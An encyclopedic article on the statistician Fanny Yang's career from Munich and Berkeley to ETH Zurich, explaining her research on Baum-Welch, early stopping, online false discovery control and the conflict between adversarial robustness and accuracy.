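# Fanny Yang: career and research from UC Berkeley to ETH Zurich

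## Education and doctoral research at UC Berkeley

Fanny Yang, whose official first name is Fan, is a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, where she leads the Statistical Machine Learning group. She finished a master's thesis at the Technische Universität München in 2013 and completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, then held postdoctoral posts before becoming a professor. Her research is largely mathematical. She studies when learning algorithms give reliable answers and when improving a model in one respect makes it worse in another.

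### Risk, regularization and statistical precision

A learning algorithm uses a finite set of examples, called training data, to produce a model that makes predictions about new examples. For instance, a model might predict the rent of a flat from its floor area. Its training error is its average error on the flats in the training data. Its risk, or test error, is its average error on new flats from the same population. Users care about the risk, but they can't compute it exactly because they don't have data on the whole population.

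A flexible enough model can reduce the training error to zero by fitting every point, including the quirks of individual leases, and its risk is often high as a result. Statisticians call this overfitting. Regularization is any technique that keeps a model from fitting the training data too closely. The classical technique adds a penalty for complicated models to the training error, but stopping the algorithm early can have the same effect, as Yang's doctoral work shows in detail.

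Even a well-regularized method cannot recover the true relation between area and rent exactly from a hundred flats. The error that remains because the data are finite, however long the algorithm runs, is called the statistical precision. Researchers usually judge it against the minimax risk, the smallest worst-case error that any method could achieve with that much data. A computer also has to find the model, usually by improving a first guess in many small steps. A computational guarantee is a proof that the algorithm reaches a good answer in a stated number of steps. Once the algorithm is within statistical precision of the truth, further steps bring no benefit and may do harm.

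### First papers in Munich

Yang's earliest publications are in signal processing. Her author page in a database of computer-science papers, *Fanny Yang*, begins with a 2012 conference paper on kernels for signal recovery, followed by several papers on phase retrieval in 2013 and 2014. In *Phase Retrieval via Structured Modulations in Paley-Wiener Spaces*, Yang, Pohl and Boche (2013) list their affiliation as the chair of theoretical information technology at the Technische Universität München. The same three wrote *Phaseless Signal Recovery in Infinite Dimensional Spaces using Structured Modulations* (2013). *Phase retrieval from low-rate samples* (2013) cites Yang's Munich master's thesis on reconstructing signals from magnitude measurements.

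At each frequency, a signal has a magnitude and a phase, which is its position in the cycle. Detectors in X-ray crystallography and astronomical imaging record only intensity, which depends on the magnitude but not the phase. Different signals can have the same magnitudes, so recovering the original requires more information. Yang and colleagues obtain it by altering the signal in known ways before measuring it. In optics, diffraction gratings between the object and the detector would do this.

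In the version of the scheme that needs the fewest measurements, four alterations give four intensity readings for each pair of neighbouring sample points. An algebraic formula turns these readings into the two complex values, except for one unknown phase common to both. Consecutive pairs share a point, which fixes the phase of each new pair relative to the last, so the whole signal can be reconstructed up to a single constant phase. Each new point requires four readings, so the method needs four times the Nyquist rate, the sampling rate that suffices when the phase is available. The phase link between two pairs is lost if the signal is zero at their shared point. The paper's solution for signals of bounded size is to add a known cosine before the measurement and choose sample points where the sum cannot be zero.

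### The doctorate

Yang earned her PhD in Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS), under Martin Wainwright. Some accounts mistakenly call it a statistics PhD, an easy error because the subject is statistical and Wainwright belonged to both EECS and the statistics department. Her Berkeley papers list only EECS as her affiliation.

Yang's 2018 thesis, *Statistics meets Optimization: Computational guarantees for statistical learning algorithms*, starts from questions that anyone analysing data faces, such as how long to run an algorithm and how many samples to collect. The first part covers algorithms that work on a fixed body of data, and the second covers experiments in which earlier results determine what to measure next. By May of that year, Wainwright's *High-dimensional prediction* (2018) already listed her as a collaborator at ETH Zurich.

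### When the Baum-Welch algorithm finds the truth

A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of observations that depend on a hidden sequence of states. In speech recognition, the hidden states might be the sounds a speaker intends, and the observations might be the recorded audio. Each hidden state depends only on the one just before it, and each observation depends only on the current hidden state. Fitting the model requires estimating the probabilities of moving between states and the distribution of observations that each state produces.

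The natural estimate is the one with the highest likelihood, meaning the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Finding it is hard, because the likelihood, as a function of the parameters, can have many separate peaks. In full generality the problem is intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Practitioners use the Baum-Welch algorithm, which alternates two steps from an initial guess:

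1. The E-step (for expectation) takes the current parameters as correct and computes how probable each hidden state is at each moment, given the entire sequence of observations. These probabilities define a lower bound on the likelihood.
2. The M-step (for maximization) picks the parameters that make this lower bound as large as possible, and they become the next guess.

In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for the Baum-Welch Algorithm*, Yang, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2015) work out a simple case with two hidden states. Observations scatter around a mean vector $\mu^*$ in one state and around $-\mu^*$ in the other. The M-step estimates $\mu^*$ by a weighted average of the observations, with weights near 1 for those that almost certainly came from the first state, near −1 for those that almost certainly came from the second, and near 0 for doubtful ones. It estimates the probability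 of staying in the same state by the average probability that neighbouring hidden states are the same.

This procedure never lowers the likelihood, so it stops at the first peak it reaches, which may be far from the highest. Classical theory guaranteed convergence to the best estimate from a sufficiently close starting point but gave no measure of how close, so the region of suitable starting points might have been too small to be useful.

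Yang and colleagues changed the target. They measured the distance to the true parameters $\theta^*$ and left aside the distance to the highest peak of the likelihood. Then they studied an idealized version of the algorithm with infinite data, and proved that under suitable conditions each round shrinks the distance to the truth by at least a fixed factor $\kappa$ below 1. With finite data every round also adds a small error. Summing these errors over the rounds gives a bound of the form

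$$\|\theta^t-\theta^*\| \;\le\; \kappa^t\,\|\theta^0-\theta^*\| + e_n ,$$

where $\theta^t$ is the estimate after $t$ rounds. The first term dies away geometrically. The second, $e_n$, depends on the number of observations $n$ and not on the number of rounds.

Earlier work by some of the same authors had followed this route for independent samples. In a hidden Markov model the observations depend on one another, so every term in the calculation involves the whole sequence, and it is not obvious that the infinite-data version exists. The proof addresses this by considering only the observations within a window around each moment. If the influence of the hidden chain's past states fades quickly enough, observations far from a given moment have almost no bearing on the hidden state at that moment, and the error from ignoring them falls exponentially with the width of the window. The window is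 used only in the proof, and the algorithm is the one practitioners already run.

For the two-state model the starting conditions are concrete:

- The initial guess for the mean lies within a quarter of the length of $\mu^*$ from the true mean. The guess for the transition probability may lie anywhere in the permitted range.
- The two means are far enough apart relative to the noise: the ratio $\|\mu^*\|^2/\sigma^2$, with $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, exceeds a constant.
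- The chain does not get stuck in one state, or in strict alternation, for arbitrarily long stretches.
- The number of observations is somewhat larger than the dimension $d$ of the data.

About $\log n$ rounds then reduce the error to $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the minimax rate. The quarter-length radius is close to the best possible. The algorithm can stall at the zero vector, which is at distance $\|\mu^*\|$ from the truth, so no guarantee of this kind could extend beyond that distance.

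In a simulation with 1,000 observations in ten dimensions, five random starts inside the permitted ball led to five different final estimates, all at roughly the same distance from the true mean. There were several local peaks, but they were all close to the true mean, so it hardly mattered which one the algorithm found. The user still has to supply a good starting point. Practitioners had already noticed that Baum-Welch works well for refining the output of a cruder estimator, and the theorem gives a reason for this. The general theorem covers many hidden Markov models, though the paper verifies its conditions only for the two-state Gaussian case. The preprint dates from 2015. The journal version is in volume 18 of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which is the 2017 volume, though Wainwright dates it to 2018 in *Publications*.

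### Stopping early as regularization

Extra steps are merely wasted in the Baum-Welch result, but with other algorithms they make the estimate worse, so the number of steps becomes a statistical choice. In *Early stopping for kernel boosting algorithms*, Wei, Yang and Wainwright (2017) asked how to make that choice in advance. Wei and Yang contributed equally to the paper.

Boosting builds a prediction function by adding small corrections one at a time, each in the direction that most reduces the training error. In the version they study, the corrections come from a space of functions defined by a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are. The similarities among the $n$ training inputs form a matrix, whose eigenvectors are patterns across the data and whose eigenvalues $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ are typically large for smooth patterns and tiny for jagged ones. With squared error,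 each boosting step with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the remaining misfit along pattern $j$ by $1-\alpha\mu_j$. Smooth patterns are therefore fitted within a few steps, while a pattern with $\mu_j$ far below $1/(\alpha T)$ remains almost untouched after $T$ steps. Running forever would fit all the patterns, including the jagged ones, which contain most of the noise. Stopping at step $T$ leaves out most of the jagged patterns and so regularizes the fit, much as a penalty would.

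To find the right $T$, the paper measures how easily the function space can fit pure noise. Take all differences between two functions in the space that have norm at most 1 and typical size at most $\delta$ on the training inputs. The localized Gaussian complexity $\mathcal{G}_n(\delta)$ is the average, over random Gaussian noise, of the best correlation that any such difference achieves with the noise. It is "localized" because only small differences count, those that separate the estimate from the truth once the estimate is already good. The critical radius $\delta_n$ is the smallest $\delta$ for which

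$$\frac{\mathcal{G}_n(\delta)}{\delta} \le \frac{\delta}{\sigma},$$

with $\sigma$ the noise level. Below this radius the function space can mimic noise too well for the data to tell candidates apart, so $\delta_n^2$ serves as the statistical precision of the problem.

The main theorem bounds the squared error of the averaged estimate after $T$ steps by a constant times $1/T + \delta_n^2$, for any $T$ up to the order of $1/\delta_n^2$. The first term shrinks as the algorithm runs, and the rule is to stop after about $1/\delta_n^2$ steps, when it has fallen to the size of the second. For a broad class of kernels, no method can beat the resulting error by more than a constant factor. Early stopping therefore acts as regularization, reaching the same precision as kernel ridge regression, the standard method with an explicit penalty, because $\delta_n$ governs the error of both. The theorem also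 covers LogitBoost and AdaBoost, two widely used boosting methods for classification, for which Wei and colleagues knew of no earlier optimal rule with an explicit dependence on sample size.

Since the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix bound the complexity, one can often calculate the stopping time in advance. For a standard kernel whose functions cannot change too abruptly, $\delta_n^2$ shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$ and the stopping time grows like $n^{2/3}$, so a thousand times more data requires a hundred times more steps. In simulations on this kernel, Wei and colleagues stopped at $(7n)^{\kappa}$ steps and compared the result with an ideal rule that knows the true function. With the predicted exponent $\kappa = 2/3$, the error was slightly above that of the ideal rule and followed it closely as $n$ grew. Exponents of 1/3 and 1 did much worse because they led to underfitting and overfitting,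 respectively. The theory gives the exponent but not the factor of 7, which a user with a single modest dataset would still have to choose. The MaRDI portal's *Fanny Yang* page dates the journal version, in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, to January 2020.

### False discoveries in a stream of tests

The second half of the thesis concerns data that arrive through experiments. An internet company may run thousands of A/B tests a year, each comparing the current version of a page with an alternative. The null hypothesis of each test is that the alternative is no better. Rejecting it counts as a discovery, which is false if the null hypothesis is true. If the company tested a thousand useless alternatives at a fixed 5% error level, it would expect about fifty discoveries, all of them false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected ratio of false discoveries to all discoveries,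 and the aim is to keep it below a chosen level $\alpha$ at every moment, without knowing how many tests will follow.

One family of methods treats the permitted error as a budget, called alpha-wealth. Each test spends some of it, and each discovery earns some back. In *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017), Ramdas, Yang, Wainwright and Michael Jordan showed that earlier methods had returned too little alpha-wealth for each discovery. Every discovery after the first can earn the full $\alpha$, and the FDR guarantee still holds for independent tests, so the method finds more real effects under the same guarantee.

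They also identified two problems with using such a budget over a long period. Wealth accumulated during a lucky stretch can allow a string of bad decisions later ("piggybacking"), and a stretch with few discoveries can leave almost no wealth, which effectively ends testing ("alpha-death"). Their remedy is a version of the FDR that discounts older decisions by a constant factor per step. A later paper, *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021), uses this kind of discounting in a setting where recent alarms matter more than old ones.

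This work takes the individual tests as given, but *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (2017), which Yang wrote with Ramdas, Kevin Jamieson and Wainwright, redesigns the tests too. An ordinary A/B test with several alternatives divides visitors equally among them. A multi-armed bandit algorithm keeps updating its estimates and sends more visitors to the options still in contention. Telling two options apart takes a number of visitors proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their average scores. Equal division gives every option as many visitors as the closest comparison requires, while the bandit can drop a clearly bad option after only a few visitors.

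The FDR procedure uses past discoveries to set an error level $\alpha_j$ for experiment $j$. The bandit algorithm runs at that level and returns its best option with a p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if no alternative beat the current version. If the p-value is at most $\alpha_j$, the experiment counts as a discovery and adds to the wealth available for later experiments.

This loop makes each p-value depend on the outcomes of earlier tests, but FDR theorems commonly assume independence. Yang and colleagues therefore construct p-values from confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the result stays valid whenever the experimenter decides to stop. They use these p-values to prove control of a close variant of the FDR. The variant is the expected number of false discoveries divided by one plus the expected total number of discoveries. A modified procedure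 controls the FDR itself.

They tried the method on ratings from 30 caption contests in *The New Yorker*, treating each caption as an option and simulating readers' votes from the recorded averages. The shares of readers who found the leading captions funny often differed by only about 0.01, much less than in the artificial examples, but the bandit version still needed many fewer votes than equal division. It made so few false discoveries that its plotted false discovery rate (FDR) was zero throughout. To test the error control more severely, they replaced the bandit's p-values for true nulls with uniformly random ones, and the average proportion of false discoveries still stayed within the limit.

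## Postdoctoral posts and the conflict between robustness and accuracy

Between her doctorate and her professorship, Yang held postdoctoral posts at Stanford University and at ETH Zurich's Institute for Theoretical Studies. The biography for her 2023 lecture *Surprising failures of standard practices in ML* dates both posts to 2019, though Wainwright listed her at ETH as early as May 2018. Two papers from June 2019 also give her affiliations differently. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) lists both the Institute and Stanford's statistics department. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) lists only Stanford but acknowledges the Institute's support for her. The acknowledgements of *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation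 under Label Shifts* (2019), which use her official name, Fan Yang, also credit the Institute.

At Stanford she worked with John Duchi, Percy Liang, Aditi Raghunathan and Sang Michael Xie, and in Zurich with the statistician Christina Heinze-Deml. Both collaborations studied whether protecting a classifier against altered inputs makes it less accurate on ordinary ones.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

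An image classifier can be right about 95 photographs in 100 and then wrong about nearly all of them after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under the worst allowed change to each input. If $T(x)$ is the set of allowed versions of an input $x$ with label $y$, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the robust error of a model $f$ is

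$$\mathbb{E}\,\max_{x'\in T(x)} \ell(f(x'),y),$$

and robust accuracy is one minus this. Leaving the input alone is always allowed, so robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy.

Adversarial training is the usual defence. At each step, the algorithm searches for the allowed change to a training input that causes the largest loss, then updates the model on the altered input. In experiments from 2020 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0.8% to 45.8% but lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%.

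One explanation was that the two goals conflict by nature. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this conflict exists in a simple setting in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a defence called TRADES that balances ordinary errors against errors caused by points near the decision boundary. In the artificial problems behind this explanation, the allowed changes to an input can alter the best answer, so the conflict remains even with unlimited data.

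Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, thought this explanation did not fit photographs well. The changes to the images are nearly invisible, and people are both accurate and robust, so a classifier with both properties exists. The networks were also complex enough to represent one, since after adversarial training they classified every training image correctly, altered or not, and failed only on new images. The loss of standard accuracy also shrank with more labelled images. The cause therefore had to lie in how models generalize from finite data.

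### How correct extra data can make a model worse

A problem with three features is enough to show the effect. Suppose the true weights are $(1,0,0)$, so that the label equals the first feature, and suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 1, 9 and 1. A model with weights $\theta$ then has expected squared error

$$(\theta_1-1)^2 + 9\,\theta_2^2 + \theta_3^2 .$$

The training data consist of the single point $(0,0,1)$, whose label is 0. Infinitely many weight vectors fit this point. Minimum-norm regression returns the shortest, $(0,0,0)$, which has an error of 1.

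If we now add the point $(1,1,0)$ with its correct label, 1, the weights must satisfy $\theta_3=0$ and $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$, and the shortest solution is $(1/2,1/2,0)$. Its error is $1/4 + 9/4 = 2.5$, so the model became worse even though the extra point was correct. The data don't determine how to divide the weight between the first two features, and the minimum-norm rule divides it equally. The error from the first feature falls from 1 to 1/4, but the second feature varies a great deal in the population, so a wrong weight on it adds a large error. If the second feature's variance were below 3, the extra point would help.

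Raghunathan and colleagues proved a general version. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features, $v$ the part of the true weights that the extra data newly reveal, and $w$ the part that stays hidden. The extra data reduce the error by

$$v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v .$$

The first term is a benefit and is never negative, but the second can be negative when filling in $v$ without $w$ creates errors in directions where the features vary widely. In the example, $v=(1/2,1/2,0)$ and $w=(1/2,-1/2,0)$, so the first term is 2.5, the second is −4, and the error rises by 1.5. When all features have equal variance and no correlation, the second term is zero and correct extra data can't increase the error. The error can rise in other cases because the norm that the algorithm minimizes doesn't match the error that the user cares about.

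The added point $(1,1,0)$ is not a slight alteration of $(0,0,1)$, since the two have different labels. The 2019 workshop paper illustrates the adversarial case with a staircase function. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the true function is one step higher at each whole number than at the one before, but flat for a short distance on either side of it. A straight line passes through every whole-number point, and standard training finds it from a few samples. Adversarial training also requires the fit to be flat around each sampled point. With 40 samples, it produced a ragged staircase that was wrong between the sampled points. With 25,000, the samples covered every step, and adversarial training did better than standard training.

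This harm depends on the robust function being more complicated than a function that already predicts well. In the workshop paper, adversarial training lowered the error at every sample size when a flat line replaced the staircase. It also helped on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and helped most when there were few training images.

### Robust self-training

If the cause is a shortage of data, more data should help, and unlabelled images are cheap. Several groups, one of which included Raghunathan, Duchi and Liang, had proposed robust self-training in 2019 as a way to raise robust accuracy. With Yang and Xie, the three now examined what it does to standard accuracy. The procedure has two steps:

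1. Train a model in the standard way on the labelled data, and use it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a second model adversarially on both collections, so that it agrees with these labels on the original inputs and keeps the same answer when the inputs change.

The first model isn't robust, but it predicts well on ordinary inputs, and training on its predictions keeps the second model close to it where such inputs are common. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the second model's standard error is no higher than the first model's, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The proof assumes enough unlabelled data to know $\Sigma$ exactly. The method then considers all weights that fit the labels and give the same predictions under the allowed changes, and picks those whose predictions differ least from the first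 model's, on average over the population. The true weights satisfy the same constraints, so this step cannot increase the standard error.

The principle also fixes the three-feature example. The solution must still fit both labelled points, but it is now the one whose predictions are closest to those of $(0,0,0)$ instead of the shortest one. Minimizing $\theta_1^2+9\theta_2^2$ subject to $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$ gives $(0.9,0.1,0)$. The error is 0.1, compared with 1 without the extra point and 2.5 with the minimum-norm rule.

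In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, each pixel value could change by at most 8/255 of its range, and the self-training methods used 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
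| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training had higher standard and robust accuracy than the matching method without unlabelled images. It recovered a little over half of the standard accuracy that adversarial training had lost, though the theorem for linear models guarantees a full recovery. Its standard accuracy was still 4.6 percentage points below that of standard self-training, which is the fairer comparison because it used the same images. For smaller pixel changes, robust self-training had a lower standard error than standard training on the labelled images alone, however many of them there were. The robust accuracies were measured with one 20-step search for harmful changes, so a stronger search could lower them.

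The conflict persisted after these experiments. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which cites both the workshop paper and its 2020 successor, is another attempt to reconcile accuracy on clean images with robustness in adversarial training.

### Rotations and shifts

The work with Wang and Heinze-Deml concerns a different kind of change, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Yang and her co-authors added a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the model's output on an image and its output on a transformed copy. The algorithm saved computation by drawing only ten random transformations and keeping the most damaging one. The test used 775 combinations of rotation and shift for each image.

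On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a standard network had 95.5% standard accuracy and 18.9% robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised these to 96.0% and 90.4%, and one version of the penalty raised them to 96.1% and 92.7%. On CIFAR-10, the same penalty raised robust accuracy from 71.2% under adversarial training to 77.5%, but standard accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 92.1% for the standard network. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by its robust accuracy on the test images, which inflates the robust figures somewhat, although a wide range of strengths did better than no penalty.

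A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which robustness and accuracy do not conflict. Suppose the images fall into separate families, each containing the slightly rotated and shifted versions of one picture, and the label depends only on the family. The best prediction is then the same for every image in a family, so with infinite data the most robust model is also the most accurate. If every version of each picture also occurs naturally in the data, then under a mild condition on the loss the most accurate model must be invariant to these transformations. House numbers come close to meeting these conditions, since they appear at many angles in the street and tilting a 4 does not change its label.

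This is compatible with the Stanford results. The theorem assumes infinite data, and the conflict in the Stanford problems also fades as data accumulate. With finite data, the outcome depends on what the model learns from the extra constraint. The steps of the staircase contain almost none of the probability, so fitting them complicates the model for very little gain. But many ordinary house numbers are tilted, so learning to ignore tilt helps the model classify them. The 2020 paper includes a test of this on CIFAR-10, using rotations and shifts instead of pixel changes and a larger network than in the Zurich experiments. Adversarial training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

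### Interpolation without noise

In Yang's doctoral work, stopping an algorithm early kept it from fitting noise. By 2021, many theorists thought that very large models hardly need such protection. A model with far more parameters than data can interpolate (fit the training data exactly, noise included) and still predict well. Those results were about the standard risk. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, working with Yang at ETH, studied the robust risk in a setting without noise.

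Their first setting is linear regression with $d$ independent Gaussian features, fewer than $d$ training points, and noiseless labels generated by the true weights $\theta^*$. The minimum-norm interpolator fits every label exactly. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, so its predictions differ slightly from the training labels, which has no obvious benefit when every label is correct. The adversary may move a test input by up to $\epsilon$ in any direction perpendicular to $\theta^*$, so the correct label never changes.

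Take $\theta^*$ to have length 1, and split the error of an estimate into two parts. Let $a$ be the shortfall along $\theta^*$ and $b$ the length of the stray component perpendicular to it. Without an attack, the prediction error on a random input is Gaussian with variance $a^2+b^2$. The adversary can increase its size by $\epsilon b$. Squaring and averaging gives the robust risk

$$a^2 + (1+\epsilon^2)\,b^2 + \epsilon b\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}\,(a^2+b^2)} .$$

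The standard risk weighs the two errors equally, but the robust risk puts more weight on $b$. A small penalty reduces $b$ faster than it increases $a$, so giving up the exact fit can lower the robust risk. With twice as many dimensions as samples, for instance, the interpolator has $a$ and $b$ both close to 1/2. Multiplying all its weights by 0.8 changes $a$ to 0.6 and $b$ to 0.4. The standard risk rises from 0.50 to 0.52, while the robust risk at $\epsilon=0.4$ falls from about 0.77 to 0.73. Ridge regression shrinks some directions more than others, but it makes the same trade-off. Donhauser and colleagues derived its exact risk in the limit of many dimensions and samples, and found that the best $\lambda$ for robustness stays above zero and grows with the ratio of dimensions to samples. Simulations with 1,000 samples closely matched the theoretical curves.

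They found the same pattern in classification with adversarial training. Training run to the end gives the classifier whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the closest altered training point. Adding a ridge penalty or stopping early lowered both the robust error and the standard error. The advantage of regularization remained when Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with changes that never cross the true boundary. They ran this test because ordinary adversarial changes can push an input across that boundary and leave it with a wrong label, which happened to about 8% of the training points with changes of size 0.1. Flipping some training labels on purpose also lowered the robust error, because it made a perfect fit impossible. A well-chosen penalty still did better, and the researchers advised against using wrong labels as a defence.

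The explanation for classification is partly conjecture. The true rule in their model uses only one feature, and simulations suggest that the penalty favours weights concentrated on few features, which are harder to attack. The theorems cover only linear models with Gaussian inputs, because the proofs need an exact formula for the worst attack. The evidence outside that setting was a small experiment in which neural networks trained to distinguish cleaned-up images of the digits 1 and 3 had higher robust accuracy if training stopped early.

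The theorems are also limited to the particular interpolators that common training methods reach, although infinitely many others fit the same data. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) addresses this limit. Some interpolators achieve the best possible standard risk even with noisy labels, and earlier theory did not rule out that others might be more robust.

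### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022, published at ICLR 2023), Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang found conditions under which adversarial training lowers both standard and robust accuracy. This contradicts the common belief, unchallenged by the work up to this point, that adversarial training at least improves robust accuracy. They studied what they call directed attacks, which are visible changes concentrated entirely on the information that identifies the class, such as a sticker on a traffic sign or motion blur on a flying bird. The true class is still recognizable.

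In their model the first feature is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the remaining $d-1$ features are pure noise. The attacker can move the first feature towards the boundary by less than $r/2$, so a classifier that uses only this feature is never wrong. With fewer samples than noise features, however, the noise alone also separates the training points by some margin. The training algorithm mixes the two sources in proportion to the separation each provides. Adversarial training with changes of size $\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}$ moves the training points closer together along the first feature, from $r/2$ to $r/2-\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}$ on each side, and the noise features keep their margin. The classifier therefore shifts its weight from the signal to the noise. Its robust error is

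$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2-\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}}{\tilde\varphi}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The quantity $\tilde\varphi$ depends on the data and the test attack but not on $\epsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}$, so stronger adversarial training always means a higher robust error.

The effect can be large. With 1,000 dimensions, 50 samples, $r=12$, noise of variance 1 and a test attack of size 4.5, the middle of the proven range for $\tilde\varphi$ is about 3. Standard training then has a robust error of roughly 2%, compared with roughly 31% for adversarial training at the strength of the test attack.

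Robust error is at most the standard error plus the susceptibility, which is the chance that an attack changes the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Adversarial training reduces susceptibility, but in this setting it does so by making the model's answer depend less on the object, and the standard error rises by more than the susceptibility falls.

Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same pattern in photographs. They pasted pictures of land birds and water birds onto random backgrounds and let the attacker darken, brighten or blur the bird. With 20 training images, adversarial training raised the robust error under both kinds of attack, though only slightly for blur. Under the lighting attack, adversarial training increased this error below about 200 images and reduced it above that. On subsets of CIFAR-10, where the attacker could black out a two-by-two-pixel square,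 it again hurt with few images and helped with many. Searching more exactly for the worst mask during training, as is usually recommended, made the result worse, and early stopping did not remove the effect.

These findings are narrower than the paper's title suggests. They apply only when the sample is small and the attack targets the signal, and the theorem covers only linear classifiers on noiseless data. Against invisible pixel changes, adversarial training still raised robust accuracy by a wide margin, as the CIFAR-10 table shows. In the 2023 lecture, Yang presented the result alongside another small-sample failure, this one in active learning, where the algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. The resulting classifier is worse than one trained on examples labelled at random. Clarysse and colleagues left open whether remedies such as robust self-training would help against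 directed attacks. They had doubts because those remedies suit attacks that leave some useful features intact, while a directed attack weakens every useful feature.

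## The ETH Zurich professorship, the research group and its people

After her postdoctoral posts, Yang joined the computer science faculty of ETH Zurich. She was an assistant professor by January 2022, when a Chinese study-abroad site reposted her group's advertisement for doctoral students as *苏黎世联邦理工学院SML课题组招收全奖博士生,统计、数学或数据科学方向* (2022). According to the biography in the advertisement, the statistician Nicolai Meinshausen was her host at ETH's Institute for Theoretical Studies. She was still an assistant professor in October 2023, according to EPFL's notice for her lecture in Lausanne, *Surprising failures of standard practices in ML* (2023).

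Yang's last confirmed rank is assistant professor. The ETH Board, which decides professorial appointments and promotions at ETH Zurich and EPFL, made several of her computer science colleagues associate professors in 2026. Its March announcement, *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026), lists Rasmus Kyng, and its July announcement, *10 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026), lists Ana Klimovic and Siyu Tang. Neither includes a promotion for Yang, nor does the December 2025 announcement, *18 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2025). She could have been promoted earlier, in 2024 or the first eleven months of 2025.

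### The Statistical Machine Learning group

Yang's Statistical Machine Learning (SML) group belongs to the Institute for Machine Learning in the computer science department. In 2022 the group suggested mostly statistical topics for new doctoral students: models with more parameters than data, high-dimensional statistics, and distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ from its training data. That year it advertised for people who were passionate about practical data problems and curious about the theory behind them.

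Distribution shift can make the most accurate model a poor choice. Suppose a hospital predicts the severity $Y$ of a disease from one of its causes, $X_1$, and a test result, $X_2$. Severity equals $X_1$ plus random variation with variance 1, and the test result equals severity plus a measurement error with variance 1/4. The best prediction is then $0.2X_1+0.8X_2$, with an average squared error of 0.2. At another hospital, where the measurement error has variance $v$, the same formula has an error of

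$$0.04+0.64\,v .$$

If the second hospital uses a much cruder test, with $v=4$, the error rises to 2.6. A model that uses only the cause has an error of 1 at both hospitals. It is less accurate than the other model at the first hospital but more accurate at the second, because the link between cause and severity is the same in both places but the quality of the test differs. No one can tell from the first hospital's data alone which relation will hold elsewhere. This is one reason work on distribution shift often draws on causality, the study of what would happen if someone intervened in a system.

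By November 2025 the group was advertising a wider programme. ETH Zurich's *Postdoctoral Researcher in Trustworthy Machine Learning* divides the work into two branches. The first, mathematical foundations, still includes distribution shift, causality and learning theory. It also covers implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to prefer some of the many models that fit the data equally well. The minimum-norm rule in the Stanford work on robustness is an example. Other topics are privacy, memorization of training data, unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model), and aligning models with several objectives at once. The list also includes philosophy, psychology and law, as sources for making AI concepts more precise.

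The second branch applies these ideas to scientific and engineering problems, using proprietary or real data and going beyond standard public benchmarks. It also covers the evaluation of large language models and their post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

Postdocs in the applied branch still need to be able to write clean proofs and follow the group's theoretical papers. They also need publications in leading journals of their own field and at least one paper at a major machine-learning venue. Postdocs in either branch have considerable freedom to choose their problems, but ETH Zurich expects them to collaborate closely with the group and help mentor bachelor's and master's theses. They must also share the group's values and work actively on their leadership skills. Their contracts start at one year and are renewable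 up to three. In 2022, doctoral students were guaranteed four years of pay at ETH's highest doctoral rate.

### The Starting Grant

The group's main confirmed award is a Starting Grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's public research funder. The SNSF's list of 2023 recipients includes Yang under her official name, Fan, with the project title "A unified mathematical framework for trustworthy machine learning". Grant 218343 provides CHF 1,728,737 from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2028. It was one of 67 Starting Grants in that round, most between CHF 1.7 million and CHF 1.8 million. Kyng and Klimovic also won grants in that round, for work on algorithms and cloud computing.

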